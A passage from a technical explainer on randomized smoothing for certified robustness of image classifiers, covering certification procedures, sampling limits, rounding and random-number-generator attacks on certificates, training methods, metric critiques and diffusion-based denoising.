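2. Take the most frequent class as the guess.
3. Set those counts aside, make n new noisy copies, and count how many of them, k, f assigns to the guessed class.
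4. From k and n, compute a lower bound p on the guessed class's true probability, with confidence 1 − α.
5. If p is above one half, return the guessed class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The second sample has to be new. If the same draws both picked the class and measured its share, chance would often inflate the winning class's share, and the bound would be too high. Once the guess is fixed, k is a binomial count, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. A wrong guess does not weaken the guarantee, and it usually leads to an abstention because the guessed class gets less than half the vote in the second sample.

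Step 4 uses a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The bound is the point below which a count as high as k would be too surprising:

p = the smallest q for which P(Binomial(n, q) ≥ k) > α

Statisticians call this interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of a normal approximation. Suppose σ = 0.5 and f assigns exactly 90% of the sampled copies to the guessed class. The bound and the radius then depend on how many copies there were:

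| Draws (n) | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77.5% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 86.7% | 0.56 |
| 100,000 | 89.7% | 0.63 |
| Exact vote | 90.0% | 0.64 |

Step 5 treats all the other classes as one rival with probability 1 − p. This is safe and simple, but it can certify a smaller radius than the full theorem does. In the earlier example, where one class has 60% of the vote and no rival has more than 10%, CERTIFY can never return more than 0.13, although the full theorem gives 0.38. If a class leads by 40% to 20%, CERTIFY will almost always abstain, however many copies it draws.

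### What the failure probability covers

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a class that the smoothed classifier g predicts everywhere within the returned radius of the input. With α = 0.001, a run on any given image has at most a one in a thousand chance of producing a false certificate. The actual rate is probably lower, because an overestimate of p_A makes a certificate false only if f is nearly as fragile as the worst-case classifier in the proof.

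The only randomness in this statement is the noise the defender draws. The statement holds for every image, including one prepared by an attacker, provided the attacker did not know the draws in advance. A better attack therefore cannot raise the error rate.

No change within the radius can fool g if the certificate is true, and if it is false, α does not measure the share of changes that would.

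α is also not the chance that a particular certificate is wrong once CERTIFY has issued it. Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that confidence intervals give no guarantee about an individual estimate once it has been made. Suppose f gives one class 49.9% of the vote and another 50.1%, and the small first sample favors the 49.9% class. CERTIFY should then abstain, and it does so in at least 99.9% of such runs, but every certificate it issues in the remaining runs is false.

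Errors also accumulate across images and repeated queries. A test set of 10,000 images could contain up to ten false certificates on average, and an attacker gets another chance at an error each time they resubmit an image. Cohen and colleagues give a correction that turns their approximate certified accuracy into a lower bound for the whole test set, but they found the difference negligible when α was small.

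### The best case

Even a unanimous vote gives only a limited radius. If the guessed class has true probability q, all n draws agree with probability qⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the q at which this equals α, so

p = α^(1/n) and R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

With α = 0.001, this gives:

| Draws, all in agreement | Lower bound on p_A | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ |
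| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 4.35σ |

These limits apply even when f returns the same class for every input and the true radius is therefore infinite. Going from 100 draws to 100,000 requires a thousand times as much computation and multiplies the limit by about 2.5. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 draws, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

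This limit causes a sharp drop in certified accuracy in published results. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, ran the standard procedure on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 draws. Certified accuracy was 46.8% at a radius of 0.75 and zero at a radius of 1.0, because the procedure could not certify any image at a radius above 0.95. The network may well have been robust at 1.0 on some of those images, but 100,000 draws were too few to certify it.

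Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra samples than raising the radius. With 100,000 draws, cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α.

### PREDICT and abstention

A system in use often needs only an answer. PREDICT supplies one without estimating p_A:

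1. Make n noisy copies of the image, run f on each and count the classes.
2. Take the two most frequent classes and their counts.
3. Compute the probability that a fair coin, tossed as many times as the two counts add up to, would split at least as unevenly in either direction.
4. If this probability is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

The test is two-sided because the same draws determine which class is the leader. It ignores the remaining classes, so PREDICT can answer even when the leader has less than half of the vote. With two classes and α = 0.001, PREDICT answers if the leader gets at least 67 of 100 votes, 553 of 1,000, or about 51.7% of 10,000.

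PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α. This bound does not guarantee that g(x) is the correct label, and it does not give a radius within which g is constant. The certification procedure supplies the radius. If x has a true certificate of radius R, then g gives the same class at any x + δ with ‖δ‖ < R, so PREDICT run on x + δ returns a different class with probability at most α.

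On ordinary ImageNet images with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of inputs with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. With 100 draws, it classified 65% of images correctly.

An attacker can make abstention far more common. Cohen and colleagues note that a change just short of the certified radius may leave the top class with barely more than half the vote. The smoothed classifier g still gives the right answer, but PREDICT will usually abstain because the vote is too close. The certificate does not rule this out, since it only covers which class leads.

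They suggest proving a variant of the theorem that guarantees a margin. For two classes, the variant follows directly from the proof. The top class keeps more than a share m of the vote whenever

‖δ‖ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(m))

Setting m to one half gives the usual radius. For PREDICT to return a class on at least 99.9% of runs, m has to be about 80% with 100 draws, 60% with 1,000 and 53% with 10,000. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5, p_A = 90% and a certified radius of 0.64, an attacker cannot force frequent abstention within a distance of about 0.2 with 100 draws, 0.5 with 1,000 or 0.6 with 10,000, even in the worst case. More draws therefore give more protection against forced abstention, but each query then takes more computation. A system that passes undecided images to a person may be able to use fewer draws than one that has to act on every image.

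### Rounding errors

The proof treats pixel values and noise as real numbers, but a computer stores each number with a limited number of binary digits and rounds after every addition. Voráček and Hein showed that this is enough to produce a badly wrong certificate. Their base classifier takes a single number x and returns class 1 if the computer finds that

(x − a) + a = x, with a = 210/255

and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the equation always holds. On a computer it holds reliably for numbers that came from adding noise to a, and it often fails for other numbers, because rounding leaves a trace of the starting point.

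With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 draws, f returned class 1 on essentially every noisy copy of a but on only 46% of noisy copies of 0. The smoothed classifier therefore classifies a and 0 differently, and the two points are 0.82 apart. Yet the certified radius at a is 1.26 by a simple bound and 1.9 by Clopper–Pearson, both large enough to include 0.

The failure occurs because the theorem relies on overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images, and after rounding there may be almost none. Voráček and Hein found that, for a CIFAR-10 image with at least half of its values above 4/255, changing values by at most 2/255 can leave only about a 2 in 10 million chance that a noisy copy of the original could also be a noisy copy of the changed image. A classifier that uses the rounding pattern can then give completely different outputs for the two images.

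They used this to build a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, relabeled into two classes. Every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The construction has to store the test images, so it would not arise by accident. They worried that a company could use it to cheat on a certification test whose images had leaked.

Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius would not help, since the false radius here is more than twice the true distance. Voráček and Hein instead round each noisy image to a grid with steps of 1/255 before passing it to f. The noisy pixel values are then whole numbers of steps, so the computer can draw them directly from random integers, using thresholds calculated in exact arithmetic. No untracked rounding remains, and the procedure assumes only a supply of fair coin tosses. It correctly certifies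 a radius of 0.6 for the one-number example.

On the ordinary trained networks that Voráček and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 images, the repair changed certified accuracy by at most a percentage point in either direction. Computing time rose by less than 1% if all images shared one set of noise draws, but drawing new noise for each image made certification about three times slower on CIFAR-10 and 15 times slower on ImageNet. Sharing the draws is fine for certifying a fixed test set, although the certificates are then not independent of one another. Sharing them would be unsafe if an attacker could learn the draws before choosing an image.

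Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for rounding failures in models not designed to fail. Their attack moves an image to the edge of its certified radius and then tries many nearby perturbations that differ only in the last few digits. The evidence is convincing for linear classifiers because their radius has an exact formula, so any success must come from rounding. With 64-bit or 32-bit numbers, Jin et al. found that the attack succeeded on about half of random linear classifiers when they measured the perturbation's size with ordinary software, and on about 5% when they used a guaranteed upper bound on that size.

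Their results on smoothing are harder to interpret. They smoothed a small network that separates handwritten 0s from 1s, and tried 1,000 perturbations per image:

| Noise level (σ) | Attack success with 100 draws | Attack success with 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 17.00% | 2.56% |
| 7 | 21.11% | 4.79% |

Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the attack on smoothing, and suspect that its reported successes were due to chance. Jin and colleagues counted a success whenever the sampled vote changed, without testing whether the new class was really ahead, and with 1,000 attempts per image some votes will flip by chance. The table supports this explanation, because success fell sharply as the number of draws increased. More draws make sampled votes steadier, but they also allow larger certified radii, which should make a rounding attack easier.

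To prevent rounding failures, Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic, in which the computer replaces each number with a range sure to contain the true value and reports the low end of the resulting radius. This reduced their attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero, but they did not test the defense on smoothing. Applying interval arithmetic only to the radius formula would miss the problem in the one-number example, which arises earlier, when the computer adds the noise. Covering that step would require a proof that f gives the same answer throughout the rounding range of every noisy copy. Voráček and Hein estimate that the standard bounds on how fast a deep network's output can change are between 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰, far too large for such a proof.

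### Tampered noise

CERTIFY also relies on the software that generates the noise. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, studied an attacker who can alter the random number generator but not the network or the images. They changed the default generator of NumPy, a widely used numerical library. NumPy takes 64 random bits to produce one normal value, using eight to choose a slice of the bell curve, one to set the sign and 55 to set the position within the slice.

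One attack flips some of the sign bits so that the noise is positive more often. Another alters the slice bits, which makes the noise smaller. Smaller noise disturbs f less, so the vote becomes more lopsided, but the formula still multiplies by the original σ and returns a radius that is too large.

The test used 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 draws. When all the noise was positive, some radii grew by a factor of up to 81, and 28% of radii grew by at least half. The factor of 81 is less serious than it sounds, because no radius in this setting can exceed 0.80, so that image must have had a true radius below 0.01. The 28% is more worrying, because it means that many ordinary certificates substantially overstated the protection.

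Milder versions are harder to notice. In the first of the two that were hardest to detect, radii grew by a factor of up to 18, and 9% grew by at least half. In the second, the largest factor was 6, and 7% grew by at least half. Three of the tests for random number generators published by NIST, the US standards agency, reliably detected both versions in streams of a million bits. Detection became likely only above about 100,000 bits, but NIST's recommended minimum for those tests is 100 bits. A standard test of whether 5,000 noise values follow a normal distribution detected the first version but missed the second.

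Dahiya and colleagues recommend testing both the raw bits and the noise, using several normality tests and larger samples for the noise. No single normality test caught every attack. Continuous checks would be too slow, since the full NIST suite takes hours to run. Voráček and Hein point out that even an untampered generator only imitates randomness, and suggest cryptographically secure generators, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true random numbers. Such a generator would not stop an attacker who tampers with the later step that turns random bits into normal noise.

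All of these failures occur because the program that runs differs from the procedure in the proof. The theorem remains valid, but the reliability of a certificate also depends on the code and hardware that produced it.

### Certifying with fewer draws

Using 100,000 draws on every image is often wasteful. Many evaluations only need to know whether an image is certified at one preset radius r, which depends on whether p_A exceeds Φ(r/σ). If the true share is 50% and the threshold is 40%, Voráček calculates that 1,000 draws would give the wrong answer only about twice in a billion.

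Checking the Clopper–Pearson interval after every few draws and stopping once the answer is clear can raise the total chance of error above α, because each check has its own chance of error. Voráček therefore uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every draw and guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, all of the intervals contain the true value.

He builds these confidence sequences in two ways. The first checks the bound only after 2, 4, 8, 16, … draws and allows the k-th check an error probability of α/(k(k+1)), so the total chance of error is at most α however long sampling continues. The second imagines a gambler for each possible value of p_A, who bets on each new vote at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. If it is correct, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α times the starting amount is at most α. The method therefore rules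 out a value once its gambler's money has grown by that factor, which is 1,000 for α = 0.001.

Voráček compared the betting method with an earlier adaptive procedure by Horváth and colleagues, which tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000 draws and allows each stage a quarter of α. The average numbers of draws per CIFAR-10 image, with σ = 1, were:

| Preset radius | Horváth and colleagues | Betting method |
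|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,130 |

These reductions in sampling apply to testing whether an image can be certified at one given radius. Finding each image's largest certified radius still takes many samples because it requires a precise estimate of p_A. The betting method needed about 200,000 samples on average to narrow the interval to a width of 0.01, compared with about 769,000 for the earlier procedure.

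Voráček also improves the interval for a fixed number of draws. Clopper–Pearson is slightly too cautious because a count can take only n + 1 values. His version interpolates between neighboring bounds using one extra random number W between 0 and 1. When all n draws agree, the lower bound rises from α^(1/n) to (α/W)^(1/n), or to 1 if W is below α. With 100 draws and W = 0.5, the largest radius grows from 1.50σ to 1.55σ. Voráček proves that no other valid interval does better. Both of his methods keep the original guarantee because they still count f's real votes and limit the total error to α.

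*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most runs of the network. Its method runs the network once on the original image and uses the local slope of the network's inner layers to estimate how noise would spread the class scores. It approximates the spread by a normal distribution and converts that into a Dirichlet distribution, which describes random lists of class probabilities. Drawing from this distribution takes very little compute. The method counts how often the top class has the highest probability in the drawn lists and applies a Clopper–Pearson bound to the count.

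Lin and colleagues report that this reduces the computation needed for certification nearly tenfold on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and by a factor of up to 494 on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4. They also claim that it keeps the formal guarantee. However, the theorem requires a lower bound on how often f itself returns the top class under noise, and their binomial bound applies to draws from an approximation. Extra draws reduce the sampling error but not the difference between the approximation and f's real votes. That difference could be large, since an approximation based on the slope is accurate only for small changes, and smoothing noise is large. The approximation also includes uncertainty about the network's last-layer weights, which is not part of the definition of g.

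Lin and colleagues claim that their method needs no training on noisy images, which is a further reason for caution. They show that standard smoothing certifies little for networks without such training, because the real p_A of these networks is low. If the new method returns a much larger radius for the same network and noise, the theorem cannot justify that radius from the real votes. Unless a proof bounds the approximation error, the method only estimates the radius, and α no longer limits the chance that the radius is too large. The same applies to a 2024 method by Bhardwaj and colleagues that uses a trained model to predict the vote counts. Lin and colleagues describe that method as lacking formal guarantees.

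## The measured cost in accuracy, radius and computing time

Randomized smoothing lowers clean accuracy, because the base classifier has to recognize noisy images, and it slows prediction, because each answer takes many runs of the network. Cohen and colleagues measured both costs on ImageNet in 2019, and later papers still use their results as a baseline:

| Radius (ℓ2) | Noise level (σ) | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
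|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

The table by Cohen and colleagues gives σ = 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 57% for radius 2.0. This must be a mistake, because 100,000 draws cannot certify a radius above 3.81σ, which is 1.9 at that noise level. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) lists a certified accuracy at radius 2.0 of 19.4% for σ = 1.0 and zero for σ = 0.5. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 test images, so their certified accuracies have a margin of error of about 3 to 4 points.

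Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) points out that at that rate, the 50,000 images of a full ImageNet test would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. PREDICT with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but it still runs the network 100 times, while an undefended classifier runs it once.

### Why one noise level cannot serve every radius

The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so a defender can enlarge it by adding more noise or by getting the network to classify more of the noisy copies correctly. These aims conflict, since heavier noise hides more of the picture. Sun and colleagues give the following certified accuracies for CIFAR-10 networks that had trained on noisy images, with the same noise level in training and testing:

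| Noise level (σ) | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |

The zeros appear where the radius exceeds 3.81σ, the largest that the sampling can certify. At σ = 1.0 that limit doesn't affect the results, but the network classifies barely half of the images correctly. To be certified at radius 0.5, an image needs 97.7% of the vote when σ = 0.25 and only 69.1% when σ = 1.0. Fewer images still qualify at σ = 1.0, because the heavier noise destroys so much of the detail.

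The best noise level also differs between images. Suppose inputs are single numbers and the base classifier is right within distance 1 of x and wrong everywhere else. With 100,000 draws, a typical run of CERTIFY at x returns a radius of 0.38 for σ = 0.1, 0.89 for σ = 0.25, 0.83 for σ = 0.5 and 0.46 for σ = 1.0. At σ = 1.5, most of the noisy copies land outside the region, and CERTIFY abstains. If the region were twice as wide, doubling each noise level would double the radius it gives. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes the same rise and fall for regions in many dimensions, and in its experiments the average radius stopped growing between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0.

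### Training the base classifier

Smoothing helps a network very little if it was trained without noise. Lin and colleagues ran CERTIFY with σ = 0.5 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and it certified the correct class for 8.4% of images, compared with 63.4% for a network of the same design trained on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained all their networks on noisy images, and most later improvements add to this training method.

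Salman and colleagues added adversarial training, with attacks aimed at the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier. For each training image, they attacked the probability averaged over one to eight noise samples, then added the same samples to the changed image and trained the network on the results. Training therefore concentrated on nearby images where the vote was weakest. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at 2.0. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 43% to 58% at 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at 1.0, and extra training data raised the 0.5 figure to 63%. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

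Adversarial training is a heuristic that provides no guarantee on its own. Using it with randomized smoothing can't invalidate the smoothing guarantee, because CERTIFY counts the votes of the finished network, however it was trained. A poor training attack leads to smaller radii, but they are still valid.

Running an attack at every training step is slow. MACER, a 2020 method by Zhai and colleagues, does without one and puts an estimate of the certified radius directly into the training objective. Jeong and Shin's consistency method, from the same year, penalizes a network whose predictions differ between noisy copies of one image. Write F(x + ε) for the class probabilities on one noisy copy and F̄(x) for their average over the noise. The method adds to the training loss

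λ · E[ KL( F̄(x) ‖ F(x + ε) ) ] + η · H( F̄(x) )

where KL measures how far one list of probabilities is from another, H is the entropy, which is low when one class dominates, and λ and η are weights. The first term pulls the noisy copies toward agreement and the second pushes the average toward a clear winner. Both raise p_A when the winner is the right class.

Sun and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 at a single noise level, σ = 0.5:

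| Training method | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0.562 |
| Adversarial (Salman and colleagues) | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% | 0.684 |
| MACER | 64.7% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% | 0.680 |
| Consistency | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% | 0.716 |

All three methods lose 3 to 5 points of clean accuracy and roughly double the certified accuracy at radius 1.5. Their results are similar, although their training objectives have little in common.

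### What the average certified radius rewards

Researchers have usually ranked training methods by the last column of that table, which is the certified radius averaged over the test set, with each misclassified image counted as zero. Sun and colleagues argue that the field should stop using this metric.

Their simplest argument concerns a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class. Its votes are always unanimous, so every image of that class gets the largest radius the sampling allows. On a test set with two equally common classes, with 100,000 draws per image, this trivial classifier has an average radius of 1.9σ. A classifier that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly has a smaller average radius, about 1.26σ, but its certified accuracy at a radius of σ is 100%, compared with 50% for the trivial classifier.

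The ranking can also flip with the number of draws. In the same example, with σ = 1, Sun and colleagues calculate:

| Draws | Trivial classifier | Right on 90% of noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Papers that use different numbers of draws may therefore disagree about which of two networks is better.

This happens because Φ⁻¹ climbs steeply near 1. Raising an image's p_A from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much to the average as raising another image's p_A from zero to 76%, while raising one from 10% to 45% adds nothing. A method can thus score well by making predictions on easy images nearly unanimous while neglecting hard ones. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system with a high average radius that consistently fails on certain faces.

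They found this pattern in trained networks. Compared with plain training on noisy images, the newer methods left more CIFAR-10 images with a p_A close to one and more with a p_A close to zero. They also surveyed papers from 2020 to 2024 and found ten that claimed the best results with their own models. Seven of these based the claim on average radius alone and did not show higher certified accuracy at every radius.

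To show how far neglecting images with a low p_A can raise the average radius, they built a training method that does so deliberately. Partway through ordinary training on noisy images, it discards the images with a low p_A. It then samples images with large radii more often and searches for noise that still fools the network on them. On CIFAR-10, this gave the highest average radius of any method they compared at all three noise levels (0.844 at σ = 1.0, against 0.815 for the next best). On ImageNet, it reproduced between 85% and 97% of the best earlier method's gain over plain noise training.

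The experiment discredits average radius as a metric more than it discredits the methods. At σ = 1.0, the deliberately lopsided training also raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.0 from 6.0% to 20.6%, which is useful to anyone who needs that radius, but it lowered clean accuracy from 51.5% to 42.0%. This trade-off is visible in a table of certified accuracy by radius but not in an average. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels, or the whole distribution of p_A when the number of draws varies.

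### A diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier

Training a special network for each noise level takes a lot of computation, and such networks are less accurate than the best ordinary ones. In 2020 Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier. The base classifier f is then the denoiser followed by the classifier. With denoisers they trained themselves, they reached a certified accuracy of only 33% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. Lee's version in 2021 used an early diffusion model and reached 41%.

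Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, reached 71.1% with the same design and better parts. They combined a published diffusion model with a published classifier and retrained neither. The only adjustment concerns the noise. A diffusion model has learned to clean images of the form √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε, where ε is standard normal noise and a shrinks from step to step. Smoothing produces x plus noise of level σ. Multiplying that by √a gives the form the model expects, provided that

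σ² = (1 − a)/a

with σ on the model's own pixel scale. The defender looks up the step with this value of a and runs the denoiser there.

Carlini and colleagues run the denoiser only once. A diffusion model generates a picture by removing a little noise, adding a smaller amount back and repeating this hundreds of times. Repetition produces sharper pictures, but each round of fresh noise destroys some information about the original, which the model replaces with invented detail. One pass gives a blurry image that usually still shows the right object. Using a single pass also makes certification practical, because the whole process has to run for every noisy copy.

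Diffusion models are better denoisers partly because they train on many noise levels. In a test on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier was right on 60.1% of images cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that level. Accuracy was 68.1% with a denoiser trained on three levels and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

The ImageNet results compare as follows, with each model's clean accuracy in parentheses. DRT is a method that trains several networks as an ensemble.

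| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 49% (67%) | 29% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| Adversarial (Salman and colleagues) | 56% (65%) | 37% (54%) | 20% (40%) |
| MACER | 57% (68%) | 31% (64%) | 14% (48%) |
| Consistency | 50% (55%) | 34% (55%) | 17% (41%) |
| DRT | 47% (52%) | 40% (50%) | 23% (50%) |
| Diffusion denoiser | 71% (83%) | 38% (77%) | 13% (60%) |

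The diffusion denoiser gains 14 points at radius 0.5 and has by far the highest clean accuracy throughout, but it falls well behind at radius 3.0. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under heavy noise the denoiser generates objects of the wrong class. Sampling may also explain part of the shortfall. With the 10,000 draws they used per ImageNet image, certifying a radius of 3.0 at σ = 1.0 allows at most 3 draws (0.03%) to be classified differently from the majority. With 100,000 draws, the limit is about 100 (0.1%).

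Some of the gain comes from larger networks and more training data. The ImageNet classifier has 305 million parameters and correctly classifies 88.6% of ordinary images, far more than a ResNet-50 can. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, Carlini and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 63.0% with a large pretrained classifier behind the denoiser. A smaller classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7%, below the 58% that Salman and colleagues had reached three years earlier. After brief further training on denoised images, the figures rose to 65.5% and 63.8%. Most of the advantage on CIFAR-10 therefore remains without outside data, but only if the classifier is briefly trained on denoised images.

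DiffPure uses the same components but has no certificate, because it classifies each input using one noisy copy instead of a vote over many. CERTIFY could also compute a radius for a vote over DiffPure's predictions, but with hundreds of denoising steps per copy, 100,000 copies would require tens of millions of diffusion model runs for one image.

Later researchers looked for a compromise between one denoising step and many. *DiffSmooth* (2023) classifies several versions of the denoised image and combines the answers, which takes far less computing time than more denoising because the classifier is much smaller than the diffusion model. Carlini and colleagues themselves tried a sampler that takes many steps without adding fresh noise. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, it raised their large classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 50.8% to 54.0%, but it required 35 runs of the denoiser instead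 of one.

### Noise that varies by image

Different images do best with different noise levels, but σ can't be chosen freely for each image, because the theorem holds only when the noise level is the same at x and x + δ. Suppose a rule sets σ = 0.5 for an image x, and the right class gets 99% of the vote, which gives a radius of 1.16. If the rule sets σ = 1.0 for x + δ, that radius guarantees nothing about the vote there.

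Several earlier methods avoided this but had other drawbacks. Some stored a region and a noise level for every image they had processed, so the answer to a query depended on earlier queries. Another allowed σ to change only very gradually from image to image. Jeong and Shin's Multiscale method tries the noise levels in turn and keeps the largest one that certifies the image, but that level is often not the best.

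*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, by Sun, Mao and Vechev, certifies the choice of noise level as well as the label. One smoothed classifier, which uses a fixed noise level of its own, selects σ for the image from the available noise levels, and CERTIFY gives a radius within which that selection cannot change. A second smoothed classifier then labels the image using the selected σ, and CERTIFY gives a radius for the label. Within the smaller of the two radii, neither σ nor the label can change, so the standard theorem applies. Each run of CERTIFY has a failure probability of at most α/2, which keeps the total within α.

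The ImageNet results, with 10,000 draws, show how much this helps. The two fixed-noise rows use Carlini and colleagues' construction without further training, while the other two rows involve some further training.

| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
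| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The dual method certifies more images than Multiscale at every radius up to 1.5, but fewer at 2.0. It stays within 5 percentage points of a fixed σ of 0.5 up to radius 1.5, and still certifies 17% of images at 2.0, where σ = 0.5 certifies none. A defender who knows which radius matters does better with a fixed σ. On CIFAR-10, the dual method loses more accuracy at small radii, certifying 45.3% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 57.0% for a fixed σ of 0.25. At radius 2.0 it certifies 6.7%, compared with 4.9% for a fixed σ of 1.0. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds with the dual method and 14.1 seconds with one noise level.

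### Noise that varies by pixel

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, vary the noise within an image, for example by adding less at the center, where the object usually is. If pixel value i gets noise of level σᵢ, dividing each value by its σᵢ turns the noise back into the uniform kind, and the original theorem applies to the rescaled image. In a two-class problem, the vote is safe whenever

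√( (δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δ_d/σ_d)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p_A)

This region is an ellipsoid, longer in the directions with more noise. The ordinary ℓ2 radius is the length of its shortest half-axis, the smallest σᵢ times Φ⁻¹(p_A). For two pixel values with noise levels of 0.5 and 1.0, and p_A = 90%, the half-axes are 0.64 and 1.28, so the ℓ2 radius is 0.64. Hong and colleagues also report the geometric mean of the half-axes, 0.91 in this example, as a measure of the region's size, but an attacker who can choose the direction needs a perturbation of only 0.64 to reach the region's edge.

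They tested a preset noise pattern, a pattern learned for the whole dataset, and a pattern computed separately for each image. Only the per-image pattern raised ordinary certified accuracy by much. On CIFAR-10 it reached 77% at radius 1.0 and 65% at radius 2.25, compared with 45% and 23% for the best earlier methods in their comparison. On ImageNet it reached 50% at radius 2.0.

No one could use the defense behind those figures, because Hong and colleagues compute the noise pattern from the clean image and hold it fixed while they consider every possible change. This satisfies the theorem, but a deployed system under attack receives only the changed image and would compute a different pattern from it. Their network also computes an offset that it adds to every pixel with the noise. Because this network trains together with the classifier, the offset could carry a guess at the class, taken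 from the clean image. The certificate would then treat the guess as fixed, although a real attacker could alter it. The preset pattern and the pattern for the whole dataset avoid this problem because they are the same for every input, but their gains in ℓ2 radius were slight, and the preset pattern lowered the results on CIFAR-10.

### Computing time today

Hardware has become much faster since 2019, but networks have grown as well. Lin and colleagues certified ImageNet images in 2026 on an A100, a data-center GPU, and standard sampling still took about two minutes each. They measured several faster procedures on the same machine:

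| Procedure | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Counts the network's real votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sampling, 100,000 draws | 9.8 s | 123.5 s | Yes |
| Betting method (Voráček) | 1.2 s | 24.9 s | Yes |
| Trained predictor of the votes | 0.4 s | 6.2 s | No |
| Lin and colleagues' approximation | 0.7 s | 10.8 s | No |

Sampling takes much longer without a large GPU. Standard sampling on a Raspberry Pi 4 took 691 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image, even with a small network. A diffusion denoiser also adds computing time. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second on an A100, so 100,000 draws take about two minutes, whereas Cohen and colleagues' network needed 15 seconds on an older card.

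The betting method keeps the guarantee and saves at least 80% of the time, but it only determines whether an image reaches one preset radius. The two procedures that skip the votes are faster still, but their radii can differ measurably from the sampled ones. On roughly a fifth of test images, the trained predictor from *Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2024) gave a larger radius than sampling supports, by an average of 27% to 37%. Preparing its training data also took 180 to 190 hours.

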